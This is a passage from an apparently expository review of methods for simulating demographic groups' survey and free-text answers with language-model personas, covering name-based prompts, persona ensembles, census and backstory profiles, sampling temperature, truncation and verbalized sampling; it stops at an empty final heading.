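The wording of the prompt has a large effect on free text. The researchers' regression gives an estimate of about 32 marked words when Llama 3.3 70B described itself as "a Hispanic man", and using a name instead removes nearly half of them. Names also raise the variety of those texts from about 0.22 to 0.29. Structured labels reduced marked words too, but by less than names.

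Both changes also reduced how often the models replied in a language other than English. Such replies occurred almost only with Hispanic personas, even though the prompts were in English and placed the persona in the United States. With the direct format and an explicit label, OLMo 2 32B did this in 72% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas, and in the third person it did so in 99%. With names, the rate never exceeded 5% in any model. The interview format reduced it to zero in four of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 8% to 13%.

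In the survey, by contrast, the interview format brought four of the five models closer to human answers, while names helped one model, slightly harmed another and made no clear difference to the other three. The effects of the two changes also aren't additive. In OLMo 2 7B, which came closest to the human answers, the interview format reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the interviewee stated a race and gender, but the distance stayed at 0.14 when the interviewee gave only a name. Random answers had an average distance of 0.25. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did no better with most prompts, because they put nearly all their probability on one answer.

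The third-person format improved survey answers only in Llama 3.1 8B and worsened them in OLMo 2 7B. Llama 3.1 8B also benefited most from third-person questions in Chapala and colleagues' study, so the benefit may depend heavily on the model.

The reason interviews help is uncertain. A transcript in which someone states her own race resembles text by a member of the group more than text about the group. If models misportray groups because they learned from what outsiders wrote, the interview format should help, but the study did not compare the models' answers with outsiders' imitations.

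The interview format also made some models drop the persona and either answer as an AI assistant or refuse. Gemma 3 27B did so in up to 100% of its self-descriptions for some combinations of prompt and group, especially for nonbinary personas in interviews. The researchers removed these texts before counting marked words. Fewer words can reach statistical significance in a smaller sample, so the removal may explain some of Gemma's apparent improvement.

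### Whether fewer marked words mean a better portrayal

The study had no human self-descriptions or bios to compare with the models' texts. Its researchers started from the view that models should not give groups different self-descriptions based on race or gender alone, and they cite evidence that real self-descriptions seldom reveal these traits by themselves. This is a sensible standard for an assistant that helps people write a profile, but simulations are used to find out how groups describe themselves. Some Hispanic women do mention their heritage. If 30% do, a drop in the model's share from 80% to 40% improves the portrayal, but a drop to 5% removes a real feature of the group. The number of marked words would fall in both cases.

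The words themselves are better evidence than the count. The researchers looked for words on several themes that earlier work had linked to stereotypes, such as resilience for Black personas, heritage for all non-White personas and religious faith for Middle Eastern ones. Both names and interviews reduced the share of self-descriptions with these words in all five models, so at least some of the language that disappeared was probably stereotyped.

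Another result suggests that the group signal did not vanish, because a classifier could still identify the persona's group from the text with an average accuracy above 90%. But it only had to separate one group from all the others. With 15 groups of equal size, always answering "no" would be right 93% of the time unless the test set were balanced between the target group and the rest, so the figure may not mean much. The classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by detecting a nationality that the model invented because of the persona's name.

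Only the survey answers in the study can be compared with human data. If names removed stereotypes that had been distorting the models' opinions, these answers should have come closer to those of real people, but in four of the five models they didn't. In OLMo 2 7B, the explicit label seems to have carried useful information about opinions that the name did not. The evidence for the interview format is stronger because it improved results on both kinds of task. But the study compares each persona only with its own group, so a simulated Hispanic woman may have come closer to Hispanic women in particular or just to Americans in general. Swapping the group labels would show which.

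### What a name tells the model

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested names in persona prompts and compared the models' answers with human ones. Online text includes its author's name more often than the author's race, so they hoped that names would reduce misportrayal. They used two names for each of four groups, replacing "a Black man" with Darnell Pierre or DeShawn Washington, for example, and "a White woman" with Emily Miller or Molly Cook. On questions about life in America and about politics, names usually made the Black personas more similar to real members of the group, relative to outsiders' imitations, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. Names helped less for the White personas.

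This is the most direct evidence that names reduce misportrayal, but the prompts differed in more than the name. The label prompt was "Speak from the perspective of a Black man living in America", while the name prompt was "You are Darnell Pierre. Speak exactly like you are Darnell Pierre". Some of the improvement may come from telling the model to be a particular person. The measure also compares an answer's distance to members with its distance to outsiders, so an answer could move away from both and still score better if it moved further from the outsiders.

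Names can also mislead the model about who the persona is. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, one model portrayed Mr. Jeanbaptiste, meant to be a Black American, as "a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". Eight of the paper's ten surnames for Black personas are Haitian or West African, but most Black Americans have neither background. This problem is hard to avoid, because a surname that many groups share, such as Johnson, would not indicate which group is meant, while a distinctive surname represents only the part of the group that has it.

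Gender causes a similar problem. A model that infers gender from a first name may misgender people, and no first name reliably indicates that someone is nonbinary. The researchers therefore used surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx., but "Mx." is close to an explicit label. Names don't indicate disability either, so they can't help with the two personas that were misportrayed most consistently in Wang and colleagues' study, the nonbinary persona and the persona with impaired vision.

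### Asking a more specific question

A researcher can also change the question instead of the persona. Cheng and colleagues recommend more specific topics, such as "should abortion be legal?" instead of "abortion", because broad topics produced more caricature in their tests of GPT-4. This is probably because a one-word topic gives the model little to write about except the persona. Longer topics didn't help unless they were also more specific.

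Specific questions reduce caricature on average but don't prevent it. When GPT-4 simulated a nonbinary guitarist, it wrote about gender even though the topic was narrow. It is also unclear whether the more specific comments are closer to what real people would write, because there are no human comments to compare them with.

The advice suits open-ended interviews and product tests, where researchers can choose their questions. A pollster comparing simulated answers with an existing survey has to keep the survey's wording, since a narrower question measures something else. Narrowing survey questions may also reduce exaggeration less. When Cheng and colleagues used questions adapted from Pew surveys, exaggeration was already about as low as for the specific forum topics.

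## Replacing one group persona with many individual ones

Even a well-worded persona prompt describes only one person. "Ms. Garcia" may sound less like a stereotype than "a Hispanic woman", but running the prompt a hundred times still produces a hundred answers from the same person. In a *persona ensemble*, the researcher instead draws many individual profiles, say 500, that together resemble the Hispanic women of the United States, has the model answer the question once as each of them, and pools the answers.

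### What pooling can restore

Suppose half of a town's residents are employees and half own small businesses. Asked on a five-point scale whether the minimum wage should rise, the employees average 4 and the owners 2, with a variance of 1 within each group. The variance across the whole town is 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. A model that plays "a resident of the town" answers 4 every time.

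The researcher now writes profiles that list each resident's age and street. If the model answers 4 to all of them, a thousand profiles give the same result as one. Adding occupations helps only if they change the model's answers. If it answers 4 as every employee and 2 as every owner, both averages are right, but the standard deviation is 1 and the dispersion ratio 0.71, because people with the same occupation still all give the same answer. If it exaggerates the difference and answers 5 as every employee and 1 as every owner, the ensemble produces a caricature of each occupation instead of a single caricature of all residents.

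Pooling therefore restores explained variance, and only for differences that the profiles contain and the model uses. The residual variance has to come from more detailed profiles or from varied answers to the same profile.

Where the profiles come from matters more than adding more of the same kind, which mostly reduces sampling error. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) found little improvement beyond 30 personas per group in a pilot test reported in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*.

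### Census profiles and what models add to them

Census tables are an obvious source of traits for personas, but many give only *margins*, the totals for one trait at a time. If 20% of adults are over 65 and 10% are students, drawing the two traits separately makes 2% of the personas students over 65, far more than the real share. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another example in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, a persona who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance. To avoid such implausible combinations, they used census data that record how age, sex, race and state occur together, and drew 1,000 personas for each state.

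Many researchers have a language model invent further details for such sparse profiles. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this with three sets of personas. For the first, a model added facts such as income and occupation, mostly chosen from fixed categories. For the second, it also added subjective traits, including personality, lifestyle and political views. For the third, it expanded the census facts into a free-form biography. Six open-weight models wrote about a million personas in total.

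The researchers then had the personas vote in a simulated 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B, a model from that year, both wrote and played the personas, the plain census personas came closest to the real results. The more of a persona the model had written, the further the vote shifted towards the Democrats, until they won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training. The pattern also held when one model wrote the personas and another played them. Prompting for neutrality made no substantial difference.

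One possible reason is that the biographies were full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", and hardly mentioned hardship. A more direct cause may be that the model also assigned political views. If it makes too many people Democrats, that largely determines the election result. Such errors do not average out over a large ensemble, because all the profiles lean in the same direction even when their details differ.

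The bias may extend beyond politics. On 20 further questions, personas with more invented content more often chose a greener, more expensive car and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the invented text changes the results, but not which results are right.

### Backstories and interviews

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, also let a model write the profiles, but they used base models and gave them very little direction. They gave the model an open-ended prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", and it continued with a first-person life story. One narrator, in their sixties, grew up poor in the backwoods with a mother who could not resist buying roses. Post-trained models gave short, evasive replies to the same prompt. The researchers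 collected about 10,000 of these *backstories* and called the method Anthology.

A backstory may never mention its narrator's age or race, so the researchers had the model answer a survey's demographic questions several times as each narrator and used the answers to estimate the probability of each trait. They then matched backstories to the survey's real respondents. A match's score is the product of the probabilities of the respondent's traits. If the respondent is a woman aged 65 or older, and the model answers "female" 90% of the time and "65 or older" 50% of the time, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. *Greedy matching* gives each respondent the backstory with the highest score, even if several respondents share one. Another version uses each backstory only once and maximizes the total score. The researchers then added the respondent's traits to the matched backstory and had the model answer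 six to eight survey questions in a row.

They compared the backstories with two simpler prompts that listed the same traits, either as a short biography or as questions and answers. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from human answers in three Pew surveys, using greedy matching for the backstories. The last row gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample.

| | Llama 3 70B: food and medicine | Llama 3 70B: politics | Llama 3 70B: AI | Mixtral 8x22B: food and medicine | Mixtral 8x22B: politics | Mixtral 8x22B: AI |
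|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Backstories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Human halves | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama 3, backstories beat the better of the simple prompts by only 3% to 10%. With Mixtral, they did worse than the short biography on two of the three surveys. Backstories were always more than three times as far from the human answers as a second human sample would be. Moon and colleagues claim larger gains, of up to 18% in answer distributions and 27% in the correlations between answers, but these are the same figures they report for greedy matching over random matching.

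When the researchers attached a respondent's traits to a random backstory, Llama 3's distance on the food and medicine survey rose to 0.270, worse than with either simple prompt. The model evidently uses the story, so one that doesn't match the respondent makes its answers less accurate. Accuracy also differed by age, with a distance of 0.200 for people under 50 and 0.303 for those over 64.

These models date from 2024, but the method is still in use. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for large simulated surveys, replaces the single opening question with a series of questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study, so that each backstory covers more of a person's life.

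A researcher can also interview real people and put the transcripts in the prompt, as Park and colleagues did in 2024 in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Li and colleagues cite that study among the evidence that simulations with well-made personas can come close to real behavior. The transcripts reflect differences between actual people, whereas a generated backstory contains only what the model predicts such a person would say. Transcripts from members of a group might also reduce misportrayal. But Moon and colleagues point out that interviews are expensive and that sharing the life stories of living people raises privacy problems. If the researcher has to interview hundreds of people anyway, the simulation is useful mainly for questions the interviewer did not ask.

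### Selecting personas to match a population

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, collected posts by individual users of Reddit, Twitter and a blogging site, and had Llama 3.3 70B summarize each user as a short persona. After quality checks, more than 160,000 personas remained. People who post a lot online are not typical of the population, so the researchers corrected the set. They had a model answer a personality questionnaire as each persona and compared the results with those of a million people from 223 countries and regions.

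The correction has two stages. In *importance-based selection*, each persona gets a weight:

weight = density of human answers near the persona's answers / density of persona answers there

A persona has a high weight if answers like its own are common in the population but rare in the pool. The researchers kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights.

*Optimal transport* then compares the remaining personas with the human respondents. Each persona holds an equal share of weight, and each human must receive an equal share. The distance between a persona and a human is the sum of the squared differences between their questionnaire answers. A program finds a way to move the weight that nearly minimizes the average distance, with a small extra term that spreads the weight over more pairs and speeds up the calculation. The researchers then drew the final 5,000 personas with probabilities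 proportional to exp(−*c*/τ), where *c* is the average distance a persona's weight moves and τ controls how strongly a large *c* counts against that persona.

In an invented example of both stages, 30% of real people score low on extraversion, 40% medium and 30% high, but a pool of 1,000 personas has 100 low scorers, 300 medium and 600 high. Dividing each group's real share by its share of the pool gives weights of 30/10 = 3 for low scorers, 40/30 = 1.33 for medium and 30/60 = 0.5 for high. Keeping the 700 personas with the highest weights removes 300 of the high scorers.

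Some medium personas must now be matched with low-scoring humans, and some high personas with medium-scoring humans. If one step on the scale is a distance of 1, the average distance is 0 for low personas, 0.37 for medium and 0.30 for high. With τ = 1 and without the extra term, these averages give the shares in the last row.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 40% | 30% |
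| Original pool | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After selection | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| After transport | 19% | 39% | 42% |

The set moves closer to the human distribution but does not match it, and the same was true in the actual study. On the personality questionnaire used for the correction, the distance from the human distribution, averaged over four measures and three models, fell from 0.264 for the uncorrected pool to 0.186 after correction. The best ready-made persona collection scored 0.383.

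That test used the same data the researchers had used to choose the personas. On three other psychological questionnaires, including one on grit, the correction reduced the average distance only from 0.239 to 0.226. The best ready-made collection scored 0.337, so the uncorrected pool already accounted for nearly nine tenths of the advantage over it. Starting from what real people had written seems to have helped far more than the correction did.

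The correction also targets people in general, not a particular group. To simulate a group, Hu and colleagues search the corrected set for suitable personas and have Qwen2.5 72B rewrite them. This helped considerably on a survey of American teenagers, but on World Values Survey questions for East Asia, North America and Western Europe, one of the main distance measures fell by only 2% to 7% compared with the uncorrected pool.

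The rewriting brings back the problem that Li and colleagues found. One original persona was a married man of 25 who cared about work-life balance and was saving for a house. Rewritten as a German, he became Markus from Munich, who supports welfare policies and volunteers for environmental causes, although the summary of the real user had mentioned no political views.

### Personas made from stated values

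If the details a model invents cause bias, researchers can instead use details that real people have reported. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) builds personas from the World Values Survey. The researchers took ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of cultural values, and had a model turn each possible answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Each persona combines the sentences for one real respondent's ten answers. To predict national averages on other questions from the survey, they averaged the models' answer probabilities over many such personas.

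The tests covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, and ten countries from Sweden to Ghana. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the country's averages better than personas with demographic traits or prompts that named only the country. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less in the training data. However, some of the test questions are close to the ones that define the personas. For example, a person's view of homosexuality reveals a good deal about their view of divorce.

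The pooled answers were more varied than with a country prompt, but much less varied than real people's. Abels and colleagues closed most of this gap with a calculation that widens the spread of answers without changing the average. The added variety comes from a setting fitted to human answers on other questions, not from the personas. Abels and colleagues did not check whether values explain too much of the variation in answers, a problem Suchecki and Florès found with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

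In one test, predictions were worse when the sentences simply described a person who would give each answer than when the researchers had the writing model word them to prevent wider inferences. For instance, the more careful sentence about someone who opposes homosexuality was not supposed to imply that the person is conservative in general. Evidently, a single detail in a profile can trigger a whole stereotype, and careful wording can limit this.

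### When details make personas more extreme

Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, found a similar overreaction on a simulated social network like Twitter. Its 500 users were personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, decided what each persona shared and whom it followed. A full profile included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", the person's 2020 vote, and lists of the people and institutions they love and hate.

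When the personas had full profiles, almost no links formed between Democrats and Republicans, although half of each persona's feed came from an algorithm that favored posts from the other party. On real Twitter, 20% to 33% of links cross party lines. The researchers then removed the lists of loves and hates, the party statement and the vote, one after another. Once the lists and the party statement were gone, links across parties increased significantly. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies, which other personas could read, made little difference.

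Michailidis and Santos removed only divisive statements and left the rest of the profile alone, so their result does not show that detail in general polarizes personas. It is still a problem for anyone who builds personas from surveys, because the deleted statements came from real respondents' answers, and removing this accurate information made the network more realistic. They conclude that the model treats such statements as instructions to follow. A person who strongly dislikes a party may still follow a colleague who votes for it, but a persona prompted with that dislike apparently will not. The results are preliminary and cover one small model.

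### How much real data the personas need

Lee and colleagues compared personas built with different amounts of access to human data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote the personas and then played them. For each group, such as men or Democrats, 30 personas estimated what percentage would choose each answer, and the researchers averaged their estimates. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. The baseline was a prompt with a single trait, such as "You are Male".

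Personas built only from unrelated data were rarely worth the effort. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the single-trait prompt had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.163 for personas built from people's shopping histories and 0.169 for those built from their movie reviews. Personas that Claude invented without any data had an error of 0.160.

Part of the problem was that Claude had to guess each person's demographic traits from their behavior, so some personas ended up in the wrong group. When the researchers used other surveys as the source and sorted the personas by the respondents' true traits, the error fell in all 12 combinations of source and target survey, and in six it fell below the single-trait prompt's error. When they also gave Claude the true traits while it wrote the personas, the effects were mixed, and some of those personas emphasized surface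 attributes instead of interests and habits.

Personas worked best when they were built from the target survey. The researchers built them from 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, together with the respondents' true traits, and used them to predict the answers to the rest. In three splits of the questions, the errors were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single-trait prompt. The advantage was especially large for small groups and appeared once the personas drew on at least 40% of the questions.

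This is a modest gain for a method that needs people to have answered much of the survey already. With that much data, an ordinary regression might do as well or better, but Lee and colleagues did not include one as a baseline. Their measure also cannot show whether the personas restored variety within groups. Each persona estimated a whole distribution, so the average could match the human distribution even if all 30 personas returned the same percentages.

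### Why a wide range of ideas is not fidelity

Some researchers use many personas only to get a wide range of ideas, for example when testing a product or looking for ways it might cause harm. Wang and colleagues studied this use separately in 2023, with the same four models as in their other tests. They measured *coverage*, the number of distinct ideas in a set of answers. Their questions included what harms might come from an app for renting other people's personalities and what to think of chatbots in therapy.

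For each type of persona, the researchers chose three examples and collected 33 answers from each. Besides race, gender, age and disability, they tried political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and random personas written by crowdworkers, such as someone who likes chicken and rice and has a cat named George. The random personas tended to give the widest coverage on every model except Wizard Vicuna, where star signs and personality types did well. Part of the random personas' lead on one measure came from answers that repeated details of the persona, so mentioning the cat could count as variety.

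Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers who only want more ideas can avoid demographic labels and the stereotypes they bring. They did not compare these answers with human ones, and high coverage is weak evidence that a simulation resembles a group. If 90% of a group hold one opinion, 8% another and 2% a third, a simulation that divides its answers equally among the three has complete coverage but makes the rarest opinion about 17 times too common. Even star signs can make a model's answers more varied, though nobody expects them to predict what people think of chatbots in therapy.

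## Changing how answers are drawn from the model

Two people who fit the same profile often disagree, but a model tends to repeat the same answer each time it is given the same persona prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer 20 Pew survey questions 50 times each as each of five personas. All 50 answers were the same for 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question. Adding more personas can't create variety within each one. A researcher can instead change the rule that picks an answer from the model's probabilities, or have the model list several answers with their probabilities and then draw one.

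### The arithmetic of temperature

For every possible next token, a language model computes a score called a *logit*. The temperature, T, controls how the program turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely option more strongly, and at 0 the program always picks it. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together.

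With only two options, this is the same as taking the Tth root of the odds. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999, the odds are 999 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces them to the square root of 999, about 32 to 1. That is a probability of 0.97, so about 97 of 100 simulated respondents would still say yes. The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities, along with the temperature that would lower the favored answer to 70%.

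| Favored answer at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | Temperature needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 8.2 |
| 0.9999992 | 0.999 | 16.5 |

Real models produce distributions as concentrated as those in the lower rows. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, put more than 0.999 on a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying the real group's majority opinion, but it gave almost no probability to other opinions. The last row corresponds to a difference of 14 between two logits. Jang and colleagues found gaps at least that large in GPT-4o when they gave it simple random tasks, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. On that task, it answered A in all 200 runs. The service they used to access GPT-4o limits the temperature to 2.

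These extreme probabilities come largely from post-training. Jang and colleagues tested each published training stage of OLMo 2, an open model, on five random tasks. They measured error by *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. This distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.44. The base models they tested were also unreliable, especially with five options.

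A very high temperature would make the model's answers more varied, but they still may not match the group's, because temperature never changes which options are more likely than others. Suppose that 60% of a group choose A, 10% choose B and 30% choose C, while the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 3, the model's probabilities become 59%, 28% and 13%. The share for A is now almost right, but B is still more than twice as common as C, when it should be a third as common.

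Raising the temperature also makes every persona's answers more random, regardless of who holds the minority view. If the people who choose C are mostly older and religious, a researcher would want C to appear among the older, religious personas, but a higher temperature also randomizes the answers of personas representing people who would never choose C. It also shrinks differences between groups. If a model says yes 95% of the time for one group and 5% for another, a temperature of 2 changes these to 81% and 19%. That helps when the model has exaggerated the difference, but replacing answers with random ones would also reduce it.

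### Tests of higher temperatures

In 2023, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as Black and White men and women at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. They collected 100 free-text answers at each setting and compared their variety with that of answers from real members of the groups. At 1.4, the model began to produce nonsense such as "fon resir' potions cutramTes". Its answers matched people's on one of four measures of variety, the share of words and word pairs that were unique, but only at this setting and because the nonsense counted as new words. They were still less varied than people's answers on the other three measures.

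GPT-4 is now a very old model, but other models have the same problem with free text. A model draws a new token at every step, so small risks of error add up. If a higher temperature gives each token a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers will contain no mistake. A survey answer that consists of one number doesn't have this problem.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used a test that separates real differences between people from random variation within one person. In an earlier experiment, participants had twice picked the color they most associated with each of 199 words. One person's two choices differed less than the choices of two different people, which would not be expected if everyone drew from the same associations. The researchers turned this difference into a score, which averaged 15.8 for humans.

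They then ran the task on ten small open models with 7 billion parameters each, at their default temperatures and at 1.5 and 2.0. They also tried different texts before the question: a persona, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or a Wikipedia sentence with its words scrambled. None of the models reached the human score. Changing the prompt had about three times the effect of changing the temperature, but both effects were tiny compared with the gap between the models and people. The unrelated and scrambled sentences added more variety than the personas did, which weakens the case for treating more varied answers as evidence that personas are working.

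A second task asked, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People's answers fall into clusters, which suggests that they hold different versions of the same concept, more often for politicians than for animals. Any two simulated participants disagreed at least as often as two real people did, but their answers mostly did not form clusters that would suggest distinct points of view, and politicians did not produce more clusters than animals. Murthy and colleagues tested only small models, on subjects far from opinion surveys, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

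In a more recent test, the most relevant one for survey answers, Ziaei had two models each make 10,000 predictions at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The models, Tulu 3 70B and Qwen 3.5 9B, had been further trained on individual answers from the World Values Survey.

| | Answers changed at 1.0 | Dispersion ratio at 0 | Dispersion ratio at 1.0 | Wasserstein distance at 0 | Wasserstein distance at 1.0 |
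|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 3.7% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.1% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The distance to the human answers hardly changed. Most of Qwen's small gain in spread came from countries outside the West, where the ratio rose from 0.59 to 0.64 without bringing the distribution closer to the human one. Ziaei interprets this as added noise. Some of the changed answers may not be due to temperature, since two runs of Qwen at temperature 0 differed on 1.3% of answers.

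The sweep stopped at a temperature of 1.0, which samples from the model's own distribution, so it never flattened the probabilities. Even at 1.0, sampling added little variety compared with always picking the top answer. An answer changes at that temperature only when the draw misses the top option, so Tulu must have given its top answer a probability of about 96% on average. Temperatures above 1 would spread the answers more widely, but the sweep cannot show whether the extra variety would resemble that of real respondents.

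### Cutting off unlikely words

Programs often combine a higher temperature with *truncation*, which removes the least likely tokens before drawing one. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

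Suppose five answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first two and rescales them to 78% and 22%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 keeps the first three, because it drops any answer below 3.5% (0.05 × 70%). Both methods only remove answers, so truncation never adds variety by itself. Its purpose is to let a researcher raise the temperature in free text without getting nonsense.

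On a multiple-choice question, truncation can remove the minority answer entirely. In the two-option case where a temperature of 2 lowered the favored answer's probability from 0.999 to 0.97, either of the settings above would remove the other answer, and all the simulated respondents would again give the same one.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, argue that the lack of variety in the 14 models they studied comes mainly from two faults in the probabilities themselves, rather than from the cutoff rules. First, the model ranks some good tokens below bad ones, so any cutoff either excludes good tokens or lets in bad ones. Second, the model gives far too much probability to a few tokens and spreads the rest over a very long list of unlikely ones. Each bad token in that list is improbable, but there are so many that raising the temperature moves a great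 deal of probability to them. The researchers call these failures of *calibration*, because the probabilities do not reflect which tokens are good.

Newer models have this problem too. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, it kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile".

In one experiment, a second model judged which tokens could lead to a good text, and only those were allowed for the first two tokens. The average embedding distance between the finished texts was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its most varied setting that still kept at least 80% of texts valid. The results varied a lot from prompt to prompt, so the ranking of the cutoff rules is uncertain. But the usual rules evidently missed some tokens that could have led to good texts.

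The researchers also prove that the loss compounds in longer texts. Under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the probabilities, if the model is to avoid nearly all bad texts, the effective share of good texts it covers at least halves at each point where the text could go in several directions. After ten such points, that share is at most about a thousandth. This applies even if the model ranks every good token above every bad one, because temperature alone cannot make the good tokens equally likely without also making bad ones more likely.

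Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested open-ended writing and random choices, such as naming a US state, but did not test personas. Their diversity measure is highest when all valid answers are equally common. A simulated survey has to meet a stricter standard, because an opinion held by 5% of a group should appear in 5% of answers. Better calibration in their sense would help a model avoid nonsense, but it would not make the model's answers match the group's percentages.

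### Training a model to respond to noise

Some newer methods build variety into the model. In *PRISM*, for example, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first collect several good but different answers to each prompt. During training, they add fresh random noise to the numbers that represent a few special tokens in the prompt. The model learns to use the noise as a signal for which kind of answer to give, so new noise produces a different answer after training.

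On story prompts, this raised the variety score of Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, from 30.2 to 41.4, and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Switching off the noise after training lowered variety to 37.7 and quality to 45.4. The method therefore raised variety without the usual loss of quality, at least for fiction. Xu and colleagues also tested it on mathematics and programming, but not on simulating people.

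The noise is random, so it is unrelated to the persona. If the training answers to a survey question were half in favor and half against, the model would presumably learn to produce each about equally often. For the model to simulate a group, the training answers would have to match the group's real proportions, and the method would then depend more on the survey data than on the noise.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

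Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling* in 2025. The researcher prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each, and a program then draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. If the model replied to a question about gun laws with "support, 0.65; oppose, 0.25; unsure, 0.10", the program would record "oppose" for about a quarter of the simulated respondents.

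This can work because post-training has concentrated the model's probability on the single best reply, and the best reply to a request for a list includes the less common answers. Variety then no longer has to come from chance. The technique needs no access to the logits, so researchers can use it with commercial models.

Most of the evidence comes from creative writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a 1.6 to 2.1 times gain in variety, with more capable models benefiting more. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, which used two small models, verbalized sampling made stories and book continuations 1.4 to 1.9 times as varied as ordinary sampling did.

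This gain may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o had a coverage score of 93% with the plain request and 87% with the published verbalized sampling prompt, adapted to ask for everything in one message. Llama 8B did slightly better with the probabilities. A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas can apparently leave the probabilities out, but they are essential for a survey.

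Small models may be unable to state usable probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 target distributions. For 46 of the targets, every probability the model listed was zero, and for another 14, the list contained only impossible outcomes. Even with the best prompt, the error fell by just 12%.

### Describing a group instead of speaking as a member

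Asking a model for a distribution of answers makes it describe a group from outside instead of answering as a member. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' terms, this changes the task from emulation to estimation. Researchers can ask how a whole group's answers would divide or how likely one described person is to give each answer.

Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions. For the persona version, they drew 100 profiles with the same mix of race, sex, age, education, income and party as the real respondents, and had the model answer once as each. For the descriptive version, they asked the model once for the distribution of answers in the population. The average total variation distance was 0.46 for the persona version and 0.22 for the descriptive version. The descriptive version was still more accurate when they matched the personas to the actual respondents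 to each question. Results from verbalized sampling and from asking directly for the distribution did not differ significantly.

The researchers conclude that the model has the right information but cannot use it when giving one answer at a time. On the simple random tasks, GPT-4o described the distribution with an error of only 0.03, while all eight ways of asking for single answers gave errors of at least 0.43. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt had already stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. The Pew questions are a better test, and there more than a fifth of the answers would still have to change. GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of the published Pew results, which would help it more when describing the public than when answering as one person.

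A description gives only totals, but some studies need a separate answer from each simulated respondent. For these, Jang and colleagues kept the personas but randomly varied the order of the options and the wording of the question, which reduced the error by 21%. They cite earlier work showing that reordering the options can by itself push a model's answers towards equal shares, so some of the improvement could come from noise. If a persona supports a policy when "support" is the first option and opposes it when "support" is the last, the variety in its answers comes from the order of the options and not from differences between people.

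### The GPT-4o probe

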